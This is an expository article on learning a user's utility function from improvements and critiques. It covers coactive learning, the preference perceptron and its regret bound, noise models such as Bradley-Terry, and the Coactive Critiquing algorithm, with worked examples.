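# Learning a user's utility function from improvements and critiques, and how noisy users are simulated

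## What is being learned, and what can the system ask?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person values by asking her questions, so that a computer can recommend something she will like or help her decide. Most methods ask her to rank alternatives or choose between them. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) proposed a method in which the system instead shows the user one proposal, asks her to improve it, and sometimes then asks why the improved version is better. The request for an improvement comes from coactive learning, a model of learning from small corrections that *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced. The request for a reason comes from a line of recommender systems that goes back to 1982.

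### Options, features and utility

An option is anything the system can propose, such as a trip, a ranking of web pages or a text. A feature is a measurable property of an option that may matter to the user. It can be a quantity, like total cost, or a yes-or-no property that takes the value 1 or 0. The utility function gives each option a number for how much the user values it, and this literature usually takes that number to be a weighted sum of the features:

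$$u^*(x) = w^*_1\,\phi_1(x) + w^*_2\,\phi_2(x) + \dots + w^*_m\,\phi_m(x)$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for option $x$, and the weight $w^*_i$ is how much that feature counts for the user. The asterisk marks the true weights, which the system cannot see, so it works with an estimate, $w$. A weight may be positive, negative or zero. *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation (and Supplementary Material)* (Dragone, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes a feature with zero weight as irrelevant for the user.

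Suppose a catalogue holds three trips, and the user cares about two features. "Museum" is 1 if the trip includes a museum. "Indoor-in-winter" is 1 if the trip takes place in winter and includes an indoor activity. Her true weights are 2 for "museum" and 3 for "indoor-in-winter".

| Trip | Description | Museum | Indoor-in-winter | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Walking tour in summer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
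| P | City break in summer, with a museum | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | Winter stay at indoor thermal baths, no museum | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A winter trip with a museum would have utility 5, but the catalogue contains none, so Q is the best she can get.

The second feature shows that a linear formula can represent a preference for a combination. This user values being indoors in winter, but neither winter nor being indoors on its own. A weighted sum can express this only if it includes the combination as a separate feature. Linearity restricts how features add up but not what can count as a feature, so what the model can express depends mostly on the list of features. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses a looser form, a sum of functions that each depend on a small group of attributes. The linear model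 is the special case with one attribute per group.

Regret measures how far a proposal falls short. It is the utility of the best option, $x^*$, minus the utility of the option shown, and average regret is its mean over all $T$ rounds of interaction:

$$\mathrm{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u^*(x^*) - u^*(x^t)\bigr)$$

where $x^t$ is the option that the system shows in round $t$. A system that shows S, then P, then Q has regrets of 3, 1 and 0, and an average regret of 4/3. If the average shrinks towards zero over many rounds, the proposals are on average nearly as good as the best option. Only someone who knows the true weights can calculate this number, for instance an experimenter who has programmed an artificial user. The "minimax regret" of Boutilier and colleagues is a different quantity: the largest loss that the user could suffer under any utility function still compatible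 with her answers. A system can compute that one without knowing $w^*$.

### Why the system sees answers and never utilities

Decision analysts have a procedure for asking users directly for the numbers in their utility function, but the answers can be unreliable. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011) describe the procedure for someone looking for a flat. She answers a long list of questions, such as whether, all else equal, she prefers 30 square metres an hour from the centre to 20 square metres five minutes away. Viappiani and colleagues point out that even professionals give incomplete, erroneous and inconsistent answers if they have no training in the procedure. Boutilier and colleagues add that users may lack the patience as well as the ability.

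In Shivaswamy and Joachims's coactive learning, the learner never observes a utility value. It observes only that the user prefers one option to another, because people find it hard to rate options consistently and often cannot produce the best option themselves.

This loses information. If the user never errs, weights of (2, 3), (20, 30) and (1, 5) all lead her to rank Q above P and P above S, so her choices among these three trips cannot distinguish the weights. The system can still recommend the best trip, because Q comes first under all of them. Boutilier and colleagues argue more generally that a system can often find an optimal or nearly optimal decision from a very partial description of the utility function.

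### Three queries

In a pairwise comparison, the system shows two options and the user says which is better. She sees P and Q and picks Q. If the system takes her answer at face value, it learns that indoor-in-winter weighs at least as much as museum. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes this geometrically. With a linear utility, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half, and the system discards the half in which the rejected option would have been better.

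In an improvement query, the system shows one option and the user returns one she likes better, whereas in a comparison the system picks both options. If the system shows S, she may answer with P or Q. Both are valid improvements, although P is not the best trip. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe the user as searching for something better in the part of the catalogue she happens to look at, so she may not find the best option. A simple learning rule, the preference perceptron, then adjusts the estimated weights using the difference between the option shown and the one returned.

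A user can provide an improvement without being explicitly asked for one. In an example from Shivaswamy and Joachims, a search engine presents the ranking A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D. The system can infer that she would have preferred B, D, A, C. Someone who rents a different film from the one recommended, or who corrects a machine translation, provides the same kind of evidence. In each case, the improvement may still be some way from the best option.

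A critique query follows an improvement. After the user replaces S with Q, the system asks why Q is better, and she names one feature. In Teso and colleagues' example, a traveller to New York would rather visit the Museum of Modern Art than Central Park, and she explains that she prefers indoor activities during winter. If the system has no feature for indoor activities in winter, Coactive Critiquing adds one. A critique is thus an answer about a feature, while the other two queries yield answers about whole options. The user doesn't say how much the feature matters, so the system still has to learn that. Teso and colleagues assume an interface that turns her words into a feature the system can compute. This could be a simple form for combining attribute values, and they leave the understanding of free text to other work.

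### Answers with errors: the Bradley-Terry model

People misread, get tired and change their minds about close calls, so a learner needs some account of how often the worse option wins. The most common one for pairwise comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. With $u$ for utility, the probability that the user chooses option A over option B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\beta u(A)}}{e^{\beta u(A)} + e^{\beta u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

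The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the chooser favours higher utility. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit she stops making errors. Q has utility 3 and P has utility 2, so at $\beta = 1$ she chooses Q over P with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and chooses P, the trip she values less, about 27% of the time.

| Comparison | Utility difference | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
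|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q against P | 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| P against S | 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Q against S | 3 | 50% | 95% | 99.99% |

Errors are most common when the options are close in utility, so the user usually loses little by making them. Because $\beta$ multiplies the utilities, doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless the scale of the weights is fixed. Noise can also help the system estimate how much better one option is than another. If the user chose between P and Q many times and picked Q 73% of the time, the system could infer that Q's utility is higher by about $1/\beta$, whereas if the user always picked Q, it could infer only that Q is better.

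The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* cites a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry for the method. It also describes a later version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of each item's strength is a weighted sum of features, which amounts to linear utility. Jeon and colleagues offer a reason for the exponential form. If we assume that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, and assume as little else as possible, we get the general version of this distribution, which covers any number of options. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

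The model remains the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training of language models on people's choices between outputs. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, report that practitioners typically fix a single $\beta$ for all annotators and comparisons. They object that this treats every departure from the true preference as uniform random noise, whereas cognitive biases push answers in a consistent direction, and more strongly in some contexts than in others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a limitation more directly relevant to critiques, which is that this kind of choice model describes a failure to optimise the true reward but does not model learning. With a fixed utility function and a fixed $\beta$, it fits a person who knows what she wants and sometimes makes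 mistakes, but not one who is still finding out what she wants.

### From ranking questions to critiques

Classical elicitation mostly concerned the first sort of person. Boutilier and colleagues studied comparison queries and "bound" queries, which narrow the range of a single utility parameter, and chose each question to reduce the worst-case loss quickly. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over utility functions and ask the question with the highest expected value of information. Both approaches aim to limit the number of questions, but the user still answers questions the system has chosen, about attributes a designer has listed.

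Critiquing began as a way to help people who could not yet formulate a request. *RABBIT* (Tou, Williams and colleagues, 1982) describes a database assistant for users with "only a vague idea of what it is that they want". The user gives a partial description, the system shows a matching example, and the user's criticisms of that example are added to the description. *RABBIT: An Interface for Database Access* (Williams and Tou) lists the operations available to the user. A user who sees a computer with the entry "manufacturer: Xerox", for instance, can require that property, prohibit it or ask for alternatives. Williams and Tou had noticed that casual users often did not know which attributes a database recorded, or in what terms. An example shows users those terms, and its faults remind them of what they forgot to mention. The system was experimental, and Williams and Tou acknowledged that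 only trials with real users could show how well the idea worked.

Later recommenders let users give critiques such as "I like this but cheaper", but only some remembered earlier critiques. Viappiani and colleagues show why memory matters with the example of a student who wants cheap, unfurnished housing within ten minutes of the university. The system first shows her the cheapest room, which is furnished. She objects to the furniture, and it shows an unfurnished apartment 14 minutes away at 600 francs. She objects to the distance, and it offers a similar apartment 7 minutes away at 800 francs. When she objects to the price, a system without memory returns to the apartment 14 minutes away. A system that keeps each critique as a lasting preference finds a studio 5 minutes away at 600 francs, which is what she wanted. Keeping critiques does not give them weights, however, and Teso and colleagues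 observe that typical systems of this kind do not model preferences numerically and often assume that critiques contain no errors.

Finally, the options may not be listed in advance. Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (2016), moved from selecting an item in a dataset to synthesising a new one. A custom computer, a room layout or a travel plan consists of many smaller choices subject to hard constraints, and twenty independent yes-or-no choices already allow more than a million combinations. Dragone, Teso and Passerini, in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (2017), note that most existing elicitation techniques fail here because they depend on going through all the candidates. The system has to assemble each proposal by solving an optimisation problem, and the user cannot browse all the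 options to learn what is available.

Viappiani and colleagues, following earlier psychological work, hold that people unfamiliar with a domain construct their preferences as they learn what is possible. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life and sees only standard machines of about 3 kilograms may never mention weight, because nothing on the screen suggests that it varies. Asking people outright can be worse, because they may answer even when they have no preference. If a system asks a student whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say "apartment" only because she wants somewhere unfurnished and apartments are more likely to be. The system then records a preference she does not have and steers her away from studios.

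Some evidence suggests that examples draw out criteria. In experiments that included a study with 40 users, Viappiani and colleagues found that adding varied suggestions to the display led people to state more preferences and raised the accuracy of their final choices by up to 78%. In *iRULER* (2026), people wrote their own scoring rubrics for a language model that evaluates drafts. When they applied the rubrics to actual writing samples, they found logical flaws in the rubrics and sharpened the descriptions. Neither result shows that the criteria were new. People may have held them all along and needed a reminder, which is closer to the theory behind RABBIT.

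The difference may not matter much for a system that has to extend its list of features, since in either case the user cannot state the criterion in advance. It matters more for what the mathematical model can represent. Teso and colleagues keep the true weights $w^*$ and the user's full set of features fixed throughout, and only the subset that the system can use grows. Their model therefore covers a traveller who realises halfway through that she cares about being indoors in winter, but not one who loses interest in museums halfway through, because that would change $w^*$.

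## How does an improvement teach the system what a person values?

In each round of coactive learning, the system shows the option with the highest utility under its current weights, and the user improves it. The preference perceptron of Shivaswamy and Joachims then adjusts the weights with a single addition:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(\bar{x}^t) - \phi(x^t)$$

Here $\bar{x}^t$ is the option the user returned in place of $x^t$, and $\phi(x)$ is the vector of feature values of $x$. The weights start at zero. A feature's weight rises if the returned option has more of that feature than $x^t$, and falls if it has less. The same rule appeared earlier in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011).

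Suppose the system in the earlier example with trips S, P and Q has both features, "museum" and "indoor-in-winter". With all weights at zero the trips tie, so the system could show any of them. Suppose it shows S. P and Q each differ from S in one feature, and the user takes P because she comes across it first.

| Round | Weights before | Shown | Returned | Feature difference | Weights after | Regret |
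|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | S | P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | P | Q | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | Q | Q | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

In round 2, the museum weight drops back to 0 because P has a museum and Q does not. The system ends up recommending the right trip, but its weights are (0, 1) and the user's are (2, 3), so it gives no value to museums, which she likes. If the thermal baths closed, P and S would tie at zero and the system might show S, at a regret of 2. She would return P, and the weights would become (1, 1). The system learns only about the differences between options that have come up in the answers so far.

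Each update raises the estimated advantage of the returned option over the shown one by the squared length of the difference between their feature vectors. In round 2, for example, Q's estimated advantage over P rises from −1 to 1. However, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) point out in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* that the perceptron may leave a mistake uncorrected or move the weights much further than needed to correct it.

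With a single fixed catalogue and a user who always improves on what she is shown, the system would not need weights, because it could keep showing her last answer back to her and let her improve it again. Weights become useful when the catalogue changes, as it does for a search engine that receives a new query each round, because the system can use them to apply what the user revealed about one set of options to the next. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, a longer version of the 2012 paper, stress that their guarantee holds even if no context ever repeats.

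### How good do the improvements have to be?

A guarantee needs some assumption about the answers. If the user improved each proposal by a vanishingly small amount, the system could stay far from the best option for a very long time. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback strictly alpha-informative if every answer gains at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of what remained to be gained:

$$u^*(\bar{x}^t) - u^*(x^t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\bigl(u^*(x^*) - u^*(x^t)\bigr), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

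where $x^*$ is the best option available in that round. In the example, the step from S to P gains 2 of a possible 3, and the step from P to Q gains all of the remaining 1. The answers are strictly alpha-informative with $\alpha = 2/3$.

Real answers will sometimes fall short of any such fraction, and some will be worse than the option shown. The general definition therefore adds an error term, the slack $\xi_t$:

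$$u^*(\bar{x}^t) - u^*(x^t) \;=\; \alpha\,\bigl(u^*(x^*) - u^*(x^t)\bigr) - \xi_t$$

The 2012 paper uses an inequality here and requires slack to be zero or more. The 2015 version also allows negative slack, so an answer that gains more than the required fraction offsets a poor answer elsewhere.

Any user fits this definition if the slack can take any value. For example, a user who returns every option unchanged gains nothing, so her slack in each round is $\alpha$ times the regret. The definition becomes a hypothesis about how people behave only when we assume that the slacks are small or average out. The value of $\alpha$ is not a fixed trait of the user, since the three answers in the table also fit $\alpha = 1$, with a slack of 1 in the first round and none afterwards. The system doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or the slacks, which appear only in the analysis.

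A weaker condition, expected alpha-informative feedback, requires the gain only on average over the user's random choices. Suppose the system shows P, and the user returns Q four times in five and S, by mistake, one time in five. Her expected gain is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, and the largest possible gain is 1, so she satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 0.4$ and no slack, even though a fifth of her answers are worse than P.

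The averaging doesn't help once the system shows the best option, Q. She cannot improve on Q, so any chance of a slip makes the expected gain negative and requires positive slack, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If she returns P one time in ten, the expected slack is 0.1 in every round that shows Q, and further rounds do not reduce it. A slip also moves the weights, in this case from (0, 1) back to (1, 0), so the system shows P again.

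### The regret bound and its proof

Let $R$ be the greatest length that the feature vector of any option can have, and write $\|w^*\|$ for the length of the true weight vector. After $T$ rounds, the average regret of the preference perceptron satisfies

$$\mathrm{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{2R\,\|w^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

The term with $\sqrt{T}$ comes from having to learn the utility function, and it shrinks with more rounds. The other term is the average slack divided by $\alpha$, which approaches zero only if the average slack does.

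The proof compares how long the weight vector can grow with how far it must point towards $w^*$. Write $\Delta_t = \phi(\bar{x}^t) - \phi(x^t)$ for the feature difference in round $t$. Expanding the square of the updated weights gives

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + 2\,w_t\cdot\Delta_t + \|\Delta_t\|^2$$

The middle term is never positive, because the system showed the option that scored highest under $w_t$, so the returned option cannot score higher. The last term is at most $(2R)^2$, so the squared length grows by at most $4R^2$ per round. After $T$ rounds, the weight vector has length at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.

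Next, take the product of the weights with $w^*$. Each update adds $w^*\cdot\Delta_t$, which is exactly the utility that the user gained in that round. Since the weights started at zero,

$$w^*\cdot w_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u^*(\bar{x}^t) - u^*(x^t)\bigr)$$

Finally, the product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the total gain is at most $2R\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{T}$. By the definition with slack, the total gain equals $\alpha$ times the total regret, minus the total slack. Substituting this and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound.

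Until that substitution, the argument assumes nothing about the user. Whatever she returns, her improvements can add up to at most $2R\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{T}$, so the limit on her average gain per round shrinks as $T$ grows. Assuming alpha-informative feedback lets us conclude that if she is gaining little, there is little left to gain. For the user who returns everything unchanged, the bound holds trivially because her slack term equals the average regret, so the inequality only limits the average regret to itself plus a nonnegative term.

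In the trip example $R = 1$, $\|w^*\| = \sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$ and $\alpha = 2/3$. After three rounds the bound is about 6.2, while the actual average regret is 1.33. Most of the gap arises because the proof allows the weight vector to reach a length of 3.46, while its final length is 1. No trip has a regret above 3, so the bound is uninformative until round 14, and it guarantees an average below 0.1 only after about 11,700 rounds. If the user makes no further errors, the actual average reaches 0.1 after 40 rounds. Analysing the same answers with $\alpha = 1$ and a slack of 1 gives a bound of 4.5 after three rounds. The theorem is useful for showing how fast regret must fall and how errors affect it, but much less useful for predicting how many questions a particular user will have to answer.

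For expected alpha-informative feedback, the same bound holds for the expected regret, with the expected slack in place of the slack. The proof takes expectations throughout and uses the fact that the expected length of the weight vector is at most the square root of its expected squared length. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies this argument to a robot that uses corrected trajectories to learn how to move.

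Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no other learning rule can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. Their construction uses as many features as rounds. In round $t$, the system chooses between two options, which have the values +1 and −1 on feature $t$ and zero on every other feature. The true weight of that feature has size $1/\sqrt{T}$ and whichever sign makes the option the system didn't show the better one. The user returns that option, so her feedback is perfect, with $\alpha = 1$ and no slack. The system still has a regret of $2/\sqrt{T}$ in every round, which equals the upper bound because $R$ and $\|w^*\|$ are both 1.

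The learner fails in this construction because each answer concerns a feature that never matters again. A system with a fixed list of features can do better because it eventually runs out of new features to ask about. In the 2015 version, Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore claim only that the bound's scaling with $T$ cannot be improved. Later work on faster rates relies on the list of features being fixed.

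### Simulated searchers and film-watchers

In their 2012 paper, Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the perceptron on two tasks with simulated users. For web search, they used a public Yahoo! dataset in which each query-page pair has a list of features and a relevance label from 0 to 4. They fitted a linear function to all the labels and treated its weights as the true $w^*$. The utility of a ranking was a weighted sum over its top five pages, with higher positions counting more.

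The simulated searcher went down the list until she found five pages that would satisfy the strict condition for a chosen $\alpha$ if placed at the top. Regret approached zero for both $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. It was lower with $\alpha = 1.0$, but by much less than the factor of ten expected from the bound. The condition sets only a minimum, and a searcher who stops at the first five pages that meet it will often have achieved far more than a tenth of the possible gain.

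In the film experiment, the simulated users did no more than the condition required. Shivaswamy and Joachims took a million ratings by 6,040 people, derived features for the films from half of the people, and fitted a separate $w^*$ to the ratings of each person in the other half. The system recommended 1,500 films to each of these simulated users, who answered each time with the worst film that still satisfied the strict condition. Both films were then removed from the catalogue. Regret fell substantially within tens of rounds even for moderate values of $\alpha$, and much faster for high values. The quality of the answers made more difference here than when users exceeded the minimum, so how much $\alpha$ matters in practice depends on how far people exceed it.

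In both experiments so far, the simulated user calculated her answer from $w^*$. Shivaswamy and Joachims then had the searcher use the relevance labels instead. She looked at the first ten pages and moved the five with the highest labels to the top. No linear function fits the labels perfectly, so some of her answers, measured by $w^*$, were worse than the bound requires. Average regret levelled off above zero. Shivaswamy and Joachims say their theory predicts this, but an upper bound only allows it.

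The simulated searcher was consistent, and the "noise" arose because her preferences did not fit the features. The labels are the human judgements in the data, and $w^*$ is an approximation to them. The experiment also measures regret by $w^*$, so a regret above zero partly reflects disagreement between the labels and the linear model, and the system may have been following the labels where the two conflicted. The result shows that the perceptron keeps working when the utility model is somewhat wrong. It is weaker evidence about people who misread or lose interest, although a small study of real searchers' clicks in the same paper suggests that most of their implied corrections are improvements.

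In the film experiment, users with noisy feedback returned a film rated one step higher than the one shown, or the same film if it already had the top rating. On both tasks, the experimenters compared the perceptron with a ranking support vector machine, a standard technique for learning from pairs, which they retrained whenever the data had grown by 10%. The perceptron had lower regret for most of the ranking experiment and throughout the film experiment in the reported results. On the ranking task, the perceptron took about 30 minutes and the support vector machine took about 20 hours.

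### Faster learning with a fixed list of features

The 2015 version treats the perceptron as one member of a family of algorithms. In each round, the system takes the gradient of the estimated advantage of the returned option over the shown one and passes it to a standard online optimisation method. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) similarly derives the coactive update as a special case of a general method for correcting robots. Changing the optimisation method changes the guarantee. A variant that multiplies weights instead of adding to them has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which helps if few of them matter, but it requires the true weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Updating only every $k$ rounds increases the learning term in the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$.

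Another variant's average loss shrinks at a rate of order $\log T / T$, much faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. This rate applies only to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate as the utility shortfall grows. It does not apply to ordinary regret, which is linear in the shortfall. The variant's bound also grows in proportion to the number of features, and it is less tolerant of errors because unusually good answers no longer cancel bad ones.

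Faster rates for ordinary regret came from a neighbouring field, online inverse linear optimisation. A learner recommends an action, sees what an expert with hidden linear preferences chose from the same set, and tries to recommend as well as the expert. A standard example is a medical resident learning from a senior physician's decisions. The usual assumption is that the expert picks the best available action, which in coactive terms means $\alpha = 1$ and no slack. In general online linear optimisation, the best possible growth in total regret (average regret times $T$) is $\sqrt{T}$. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains that slower growth should be possible here because each of the expert's choices is optimal for the weights that define the regret, and so carries more information about them. Earlier methods had used this to obtain total regret that grows only with the logarithm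 of $T$. They tracked the region where the true weights could still lie and moved the estimate to its centre, but each round took longer to compute as the region acquired more boundaries.

In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the dependence on $T$ with an efficient method whose total regret is at most proportional to the number of features $d$. They report that an AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt, and that they then verified the proofs. In *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, Sakaue (2026) lowered the order to $\sqrt{d}$ with a randomised method not proven to run in polynomial time. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) then achieved total regret below $13\sqrt{d}$ in polynomial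 time, for feature and weight vectors of length at most one.

No method can beat the order $\sqrt{d}$, by essentially the same argument as the 2012 lower bound, with $d$ rounds instead of $T$. An adversary can present an untested feature in each of the first $d$ rounds, after which none are left.

The new algorithms differ from the perceptron in the size of their steps. The perceptron adds the whole feature difference every time, no matter how many similar answers it has already received. The algorithm of Cai and colleagues keeps a matrix that records how much the answers have revealed in each direction, and it takes shorter steps in directions where they have revealed more. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues also deletes an entry from this record once the estimate has moved far from where it was when the entry was made.

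These results also apply to coactive learning when the user's answers are not optimal. Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both note that their proofs only need each answer to be at least as good as the recommendation. The proofs then bound the total gain from the user's answers. If her feedback is strictly alpha-informative, dividing by $\alpha$ gives a bound on total regret of $13\sqrt{d}/\alpha$. The corresponding bound for the perceptron is $2\sqrt{T}/\alpha$, so the newer bound is better after roughly $42d$ rounds, or about 85 rounds with two features. For a user who answers only a dozen questions, the perceptron's 2012 bound is still smaller, although neither is likely to be informative that early.

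Errors in the user's answers are harder to handle. Cai and colleagues allow answers that are worse than the recommendation by a total of at most $C$, with total regret of order $d + C$, but the designer must supply an upper limit on $C$ in advance. The steps shrink so quickly that the estimate can move only a limited total distance, so if bad answers push it too far away, it cannot return even if every later answer is error-free. The perceptron does not need such a limit. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, Sakaue (2026) achieves regret of order $\sqrt{d} + d^{1/4}\sqrt{D_T}$ relative to what the user actually chose, where $D_T$ is the total by which her answers fall short of the best options. The system does not need to know $D_T$ in advance.

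### When neither side can find the best option

All of these bounds assume the system can find the option that scores highest under its own weights, which it can't do for many planning problems. In the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the lowest-cost tour through a set of points, an exact solution quickly becomes impractical as points are added, and a human expert will usually repair a proposed tour in small steps. Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore assume only that the system's proposal is locally optimal, meaning no single permitted change improves it under the current weights. The expert makes a series of such changes, each worth at least some minimum $\kappa$ to her, and stops when no change is worth the effort.

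The proof of the 2012 bound can fail when the expert makes several changes, because the final solution may score higher than the proposal even under the system's own weights, making the term $w_t\cdot\Delta_t$ positive. Goetschalckx and colleagues avoid this by learning from the last intermediate solution that scores below the proposal under the current weights. At least one such solution must exist, because the expert's first change started from a local optimum.

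They measure the expert's effort instead of regret, counting the changes she makes. For the ordinary perceptron, the average number of changes per problem is at most $2R\,\|w^*\|/(\kappa\sqrt{T})$. If the system multiplies each update by the number of changes, the bound becomes $4R^2\|w^*\|^2/(\kappa^2 T)$, so the total number of changes stays finite however many problems arrive. This is consistent with the 2012 lower bound, in which the user gains only $2/\sqrt{T}$ per round. When $\kappa$ is that small, the new bound allows one change in every round, as happens in that construction.

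Goetschalckx and colleagues used simulated experts to compare the rules on path planning, tours for one and for several salespersons, and web ranking. The version that weights updates by effort generally did best when the feedback was noisy. It did worst on tours for several salespersons when the feedback had no noise, possibly because it gave too much weight to the first few problems, where the proposals needed the most repair. Rules that fully corrected every mistake at once did no better than the perceptron, and the researchers attribute this to those rules' sensitivity to noise.

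The noise in the planning tests came from features hidden from the system. For example, the expert judged solutions by 11 features, but the system had access to only 10. No weights on those 10 features could reduce the expert's effort to zero, however many corrections she made.

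## How does a critique reveal a feature the system lacked?

Suppose the system in the trip example has only one feature, "museum". S and Q both lack a museum, so the system gives them the same score whatever the museum weight is. The user's true weights are still 2 for "museum" and 3 for "indoor-in-winter".

In round 1, the system shows S, the user returns P, and the museum weight rises from 0 to 1. In round 2, the system shows P, she returns Q, and the weight falls back to 0, so all three trips tie again. Moving from S to P makes sense only if the museum weight is positive, and moving from P to Q only if it is negative. With only this feature, her answers contradict each other, although she has made no mistake. If the system settles ties in favour of S and she keeps answering the same way, these two rounds repeat indefinitely, with regrets of 3 and 1, averaging 2.

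A designer could try to prevent this by listing every combination of attributes in advance. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 760 combinations of just two attribute values. Teso and colleagues object that such lists grow very quickly, which makes learning harder, and still omit any criterion nobody anticipated. Coactive Critiquing starts with a short list, perhaps from a domain expert or a questionnaire, and lets the user extend it.

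### The algorithm step by step

The system keeps a record of every pair of shown and returned options. Each round has up to six steps:

1. The system shows the option that scores highest under its current features and weights.
2. In the improvement query, the user returns an option she likes better, and the system adds the pair to its record.
3. The system tests whether any weights on its current features would rank every returned option in the record above the one it replaced. If such weights exist, it goes straight to step 6.
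4. In the critique query, the system asks why the returned option is better, and the user names one feature.
5. The system appends this feature to its list and gives it a weight of zero.
6. The preference perceptron updates the weights as before, using the new feature too if there is one.

The process ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the user is satisfied.

To say what a good answer in step 4 would be, Teso and colleagues split the user's gain into contributions. The contribution of feature $i$ is its true weight times its change:

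$$c_i = w^*_i\,\bigl(\phi_i(\bar{x}) - \phi_i(x)\bigr)$$

The features' contributions add up to the utility difference between the two options. When Q replaces P, "museum" contributes 2 × (0 − 1) = −2 and "indoor-in-winter" contributes 3 × (1 − 0) = 3, for a total gain of 1. In an ideal critique, the user names the feature with the largest contribution, here "indoor-in-winter". This is not always the feature with the largest weight, because a feature with the same value in both options contributes nothing.

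The method relies on what Teso and colleagues call a modest "local rationality" assumption. Given two different options, the user can name at least one feature that accounts for a significant part of the utility difference between them. She doesn't have to list her criteria in general or pick the best possible reason. If the returned option is better, at least one feature must contribute positively, since the contributions add up to a positive number, but none of them has to be significant. When a gain is made up of twenty small advantages, no single feature explains it well, and the user may be unable to name one.

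With critiques, the example runs as follows:

| Round | Weights before | Shown | Returned | Critique | Weights after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | museum 0 | S | P | not asked | museum 1 | 3 |
| 2 | museum 1 | P | Q | indoor-in-winter | museum 0, indoor-in-winter 1 | 1 |
| 3 | museum 0, indoor-in-winter 1 | Q | none | not asked | unchanged | 0 |

After round 2, no museum weight can account for both answers, so the system asks for a critique. It adds "indoor-in-winter" with a weight of zero, and the update from P to Q then raises that weight to 1. The system proposes Q next. The final weights, (0, 1), match those of the system that started with both features, so the missing feature added one question for the user but no extra rounds.

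The new feature's weight of 1 came from the improvement, not the critique, and it would have been the same whether the user's true weight was 3 or 300. The perceptron doesn't reprocess earlier answers after it gains a new feature. This doesn't affect the result in this example, because S and P do not differ in "indoor-in-winter". In a longer session, earlier answers may have depended on the new feature, and the weights would not reflect this.

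### When should the system ask?

Asking for a critique every time would waste the user's effort, while asking too rarely could leave the system without a feature it needs. The test in step 3 is a compromise. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the record of pairs, the system looks for a weight vector $w$ such that

$$w\cdot\bigl(\phi(\bar{x}) - \phi(x)\bigr) > 0 \quad \text{for every pair } (x, \bar{x}) \text{ in } \mathcal{D}$$

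This is a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve. If the user never errs, her true weights on the full list of features satisfy every inequality, so when no weights on the shorter list do, the system lacks a feature that matters to her.

Sometimes the test detects the missing feature after one answer. If the user had replaced S with Q in round 1, the difference in "museum" would have been zero, so no museum weight could have made Q score higher than S, and the system would have asked for a critique. In other cases, the available features can explain her choice even though one is missing. Suppose the catalogue also contained a winter trip with both a museum and indoor activities, worth 5 to her. If she replaced S with that trip, a positive museum weight would explain her choice, and the system would not ask. If it then happened to show the same trip again, it would have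 found the best option and would not need the missing feature until the catalogue changed. If it showed P, she would replace P with the winter trip, and the test would fail because both trips have a museum.

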